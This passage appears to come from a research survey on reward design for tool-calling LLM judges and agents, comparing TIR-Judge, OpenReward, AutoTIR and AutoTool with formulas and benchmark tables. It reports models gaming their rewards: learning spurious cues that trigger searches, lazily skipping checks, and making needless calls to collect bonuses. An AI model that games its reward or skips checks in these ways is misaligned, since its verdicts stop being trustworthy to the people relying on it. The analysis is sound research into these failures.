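The judge may not have to recognise helpfulness and safety cases to learn not to call a tool for them. Xu and colleagues also wrote separate instructions for judging without tools. These leave out Python, and the version for scoring a single response asks whether it is harmless. The wording suggests that they used these instructions for the helpfulness and safety cases. If so, the judge could learn not to call a tool when it sees these instructions, without learning anything about which responses a tool can check.

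Reinforcement learning can teach a model to associate irrelevant cues with tool calls. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a problem-solving agent on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and put a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label before every factual question. When they later put the tag before school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so scoring only the answers would hardly have revealed the extra searches. Tags that suggested code had little effect in the same experiment, apparently because the agent had not learned to use Python well.

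### What training changed

TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 75.7% in pairwise judging on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that can be checked by a program or against a reference. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 65.5% without a code interpreter and 65.7% with one. The gain from training reflects practice at both judging and using code. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same cases with code execution disabled. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

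Needless calls probably did not cause that small loss, because the reward already discouraged calls on helpfulness and safety cases. Learning to write code may have taken some training effort away from those cases.

Training on chat alone or reasoning alone transferred poorly to other tasks, so the mixture was useful. The syntax error rate in the judge's code also fell from 4.95% to 1.20%. But these results measure verdicts and code, and a judge could improve on both without getting better at choosing its checks. Measuring that would require comparing how often it skipped available checks and how often it called tools needlessly, before and after training.

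### Paying a judge to search

TIR-Judge earns nothing extra for making a check. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, added a payment for suitable tool use to the reward of a judge that compares long factual answers. The judge runs on Qwen2.5-7B and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv and medical papers on PubMed. With the weight they used, the reward amounts to

$$R = V(1 + 0.5\,T),$$

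where $V$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $T$ is 1 if the judge chose the appropriate tool. A right verdict earns 1.5 with a suitable search and 1 without. A wrong verdict earns nothing, so the judge can't make up for bad judging by searching more.

Hu and colleagues tested this design by changing the reward. When the reward depended only on a right verdict, the judge stopped using tools, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate, a pattern they call "lazy searching". When they rewarded tool use even if the verdict was wrong, the judge searched too much in both training and later tests. Doubling the reward for tool use, but still giving it only for right verdicts, did not significantly change accuracy.

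This is unusually direct evidence about judges, because the judge and the tools stayed the same while the reward changed. Deng and colleagues rewarded a judge of contest programs only for correct verdicts, and it also stopped checking. But Zeng and colleagues found that this kind of reward made a problem-solving model call tools more often. The difference may depend on whether calls help early in training. When they help, attempts that include calls get more reward and become more common. Otherwise, the model stops making them.

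The reward in OpenReward can, in principle, favour needless searches. A judge that is right 97% of the time without searching receives 0.97 on average. If it makes a suitable search every time, it receives $1.5q$ on average, where $q$ is its accuracy with searching. Searching therefore earns the higher reward even if it lowers accuracy by 32 points, to 65%. This may not have mattered in training, because Hu and colleagues generated the questions from documents so that answering them would require outside evidence. But with such questions, the judge had little chance to learn when not to search.

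OpenReward was trained on pairs of answers that a model wrote to the same question, one with the source document and one without it. The answer written with the document was counted as better. On test pairs made the same way, OpenReward averaged 91.3%, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o with tools and 68.0% for a text-only judge given further training on the same pairs. Its large advantage was limited to questions like the ones it had trained on. On two outside benchmarks, it averaged 78.5%, against 78.1% for the text-only judge RRM-7B.

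The same kind of condition can apply within a single call. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave a problem-solving model credit for a call's arguments only if the model had picked the right tool. Replacing this with a reward that added up the parts lowered accuracy on the API-Bank benchmark from 72.2% to 65.3%. The method teaches a model how to call a tool but not when, because its reinforcement updates excluded examples that needed no call.

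### Milder penalties and balanced practice

Two systems for problem-solving leave more of the decision to the model. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTIR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose between a search engine, a code interpreter and no tool. Their reward is

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{act}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{out}},$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ scores the answer. The action score $r_{\text{act}}$ is 1 for a suitable tool and −1 for the wrong one, such as a web search on a mathematics problem. On general requests it is always 1, so the model's choice affects its reward only through the quality of the answer.

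Wei and colleagues give a correct mathematics answer a reward of 1.0 if the model ran code and 0.8 if it searched the web. Choosing the wrong tool therefore lowers the reward by 0.2, whereas an unapproved call lowers TIR-Judge's reward by 0.9. With the smaller penalty, an unusual call can still raise the expected reward if it makes a correct answer much more likely. Wei and colleagues also included factual questions that the model could already answer, to discourage it from searching for everything.

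AutoTIR scored 51.0% on a test of following instructions, while four other models trained to use tools scored 13% to 29%. But AutoTIR's model scored 67.7% before training, so letting it choose whether to call a tool on general requests didn't fully protect that ability. This could matter a great deal for a judge, which must follow grading criteria and give its verdict in the required form.

The second system, AutoTool, can zoom in on part of an image. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to begin each response with a marker that turns the zoom tool on or off. A correct answer earns a bonus if the model uses the tool when it is on and doesn't use it when it is off. A wrong answer after a tool call incurs a penalty.

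Left to choose from the start, the model soon settled on working without the tool. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues adjusted the bonuses according to $F$, the share of recent attempts with the tool on:

$$w_{\text{on}} = 1.2 + 0.5 - F, \qquad w_{\text{off}} = 1.2 - 0.5 + F.$$

If 10% of attempts have the tool on, a correct answer earns a bonus of 1.6 with the tool and 0.8 without it. If half the attempts have the tool on, both bonuses are 1.2. Near the end of training, the researchers fixed both at 1.2 and let the model choose freely whether to use the tool.

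On V*, a test of small details in large images, the model scored 84.3% with no balancing, 90.1% when balancing stopped at step 60 of 80, and 89.0% when it continued to the end. A model trained without the tool scored 85.3%, and one trained to zoom in on every question scored 87.4%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from enough practice both with and without the tool, and the final period of free choice added little.

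### How a penalty turns overuse into skipping

An operator whose judge makes too many calls may want to deduct something from its reward for each one. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each call costs $d$. If the judge makes at most one call, calling pays when

$$q - p > d.$$

By the earlier rule, a check is worth making when $q - p > c/S$, where $S$ is the cost of a wrong verdict and $c$ is the cost of a check, so the penalty $d$ should equal $c/S$. If a wrong verdict costs 2 dollars and a check costs 5 cents, $d$ should be 0.025. A penalty of 0.2 would treat the check as if it cost 40 cents. The judge would then learn to skip checks that add 10 or 15 points of accuracy, and the drop in calls would look like greater efficiency.

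Even a well-chosen penalty can cause skipping if it starts too early. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time by reading alone, and only 72% of the time when it calls a tool, because it writes poor code. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the average reward is 0.67 for calling and 0.70 for reading, so training makes calls rarer. With practice, the judge might have reached 95% with code, for an average reward of 0.90. But once it skips the call in all its attempts at a case, it stops practising, and training has no examples in which calling gets a higher reward.

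A model can stop calling tools during training even when nothing explicitly penalizes calls. *ParaVT* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions about videos, reports that the average number of calls fell from 2.5 to zero by the seventh training step. A penalty for skipping tools kept the model calling them, but its output was still often badly formatted.

A penalty only for calls that end in a wrong answer looks fairer, but it discourages tools most on hard cases. AutoTool has such a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 plus the 1.2 bonus in either mode, and a wrong answer loses 0.6 after a call and nothing otherwise, calling pays when

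$$2.2q - 0.6(1-q) > 2.2p.$$

The tool must raise accuracy by just over two points when the model alone is right 90% of the time, and by more than 17 points when it is right only 20% of the time. In practice, Ma and colleagues found that varying this penalty between 0 and 0.8 changed accuracy very little, perhaps because balancing kept the tool in use for most of training.

Yang and colleagues instead penalised only calls that a second model, GPT-5 Nano, considered unnecessary, deducting 0.5 for each. This removed the effect of the web-index tag, and the agent searched on only 0.2% of the school mathematics problems with or without the tag. Because these problems never require a search, this result alone doesn't show whether the agent has become selective or has stopped searching.

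The definition of "necessary" could also cause skipping. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer without it, and calls for trivial arithmetic don't qualify. But the agent in training may be less competent, and if it gets simple sums wrong, it will learn from the penalty to avoid a calculator it needs. GPT-5 Nano can also misclassify calls. If it wrongly labelled 20% of needed calls as unnecessary, each needed call would carry an average penalty of 0.1, and calls that added less than 10 points of accuracy would lower the agent's expected reward.

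A more precise approach is to compare each call with what the model could have done alone. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains a problem-solving model together with an estimate, made at the start of each question, of the model's chance of success. The 7-billion-parameter version learned to distinguish questions it could answer from memory from those that needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.93, using only whether its final answers were right or wrong. The method made 53% fewer unnecessary calls than the best competing reinforcement-learning method.

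Training a model to use tools before rewarding it only for accuracy can keep its tool use from collapsing. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was first rewarded for using image tools and then only for accurate answers. It still made three to five calls per question in the second stage. But when the first stage rewarded every call, useful or not, the model made many redundant ones, so the early rewards must depend on whether the calls are useful.

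Training can also make calls less harmful without making the model more selective. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL without tools, then tested it with a tool for enlarging parts of images. Calls did less harm after training, mainly because the model made far fewer of them, both on questions it could answer alone and on those it couldn't.

### Comparing trained judges

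The uneven gains that You and colleagues found for agentic judges come from three benchmarks of paired answers, and one of their figures needs correcting. They give TIR-Judge 8B a score of 66.7% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. Xu and colleagues report 72.0% for the version that You and colleagues used on the other two benchmarks, an 8B judge trained without a teacher that compares answers in pairs. The 66.7% and its four component scores match those of the 4B judge trained with a teacher, which scores answers one at a time.

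The table uses the corrected figure. RewardAgent and VerifiAgent are the routing judges described earlier. The last row, from Xu and colleagues, shows the model they trained to make TIR-Judge.

| | Tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge 8B | Yes | 89.1% | 83.7% | 72.0% |
| RewardAgent | Yes | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
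| Themis | Yes | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| RRM-7B | No | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 7B | No | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| Think-RM 7B | No | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | No | 87.0% | 77.9% | 67.5% |

You and colleagues concluded that strong text-only judges match or slightly beat the best agentic judge on JudgeBench. After the correction, TIR-Judge leads the text-only judges in their comparison by at least four points. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the other judges with tools mostly score below the text-only ones. Themis, which did well on its own test, scores close to chance on all three benchmarks.

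Much of TIR-Judge's lead comes from its base model. Untrained Qwen3-8B already beats the three trained text-only judges on two benchmarks and nearly ties the best of them on the third. Training added 2.1, 5.8 and 4.5 points to its scores. A larger text-only judge, RRM-32B, beats TIR-Judge on all three benchmarks, scoring 91.2%, 85.4% and 76.0%. The base model also matters for RewardAgent, which scored 69.7% on RM-Bench and 59.4% on JudgeBench when Xu and colleagues ran it with Qwen3, well above the scores in the table.

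You et al. also caution that these benchmarks only partly test whether a judge can seek evidence. Each supplies a fixed pair of answers and a label, and scores only the final choice. A judge can pick the better answer without checking anything, and the score doesn't separate the effects of its tool choices, the evidence it found and its decision to stop. The researchers recommend dedicated tests of evidence-seeking, and suggest environment-based benchmarks such as *AJ-Bench* to complement fixed pairs.

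High scores on fixed pairs may also fail to predict how useful a judge is for selecting answers. Xu and colleagues had TIR-Judge choose among 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the answers, taking the most common one solved 4 problems, using RRM-7B to choose solved 8, and using TIR-Judge-Zero 8B to compare answers in pairs solved 13. When the stronger Qwen3-32B wrote them in its reasoning mode, taking the most common answer solved 26 problems and using either judge solved 25.
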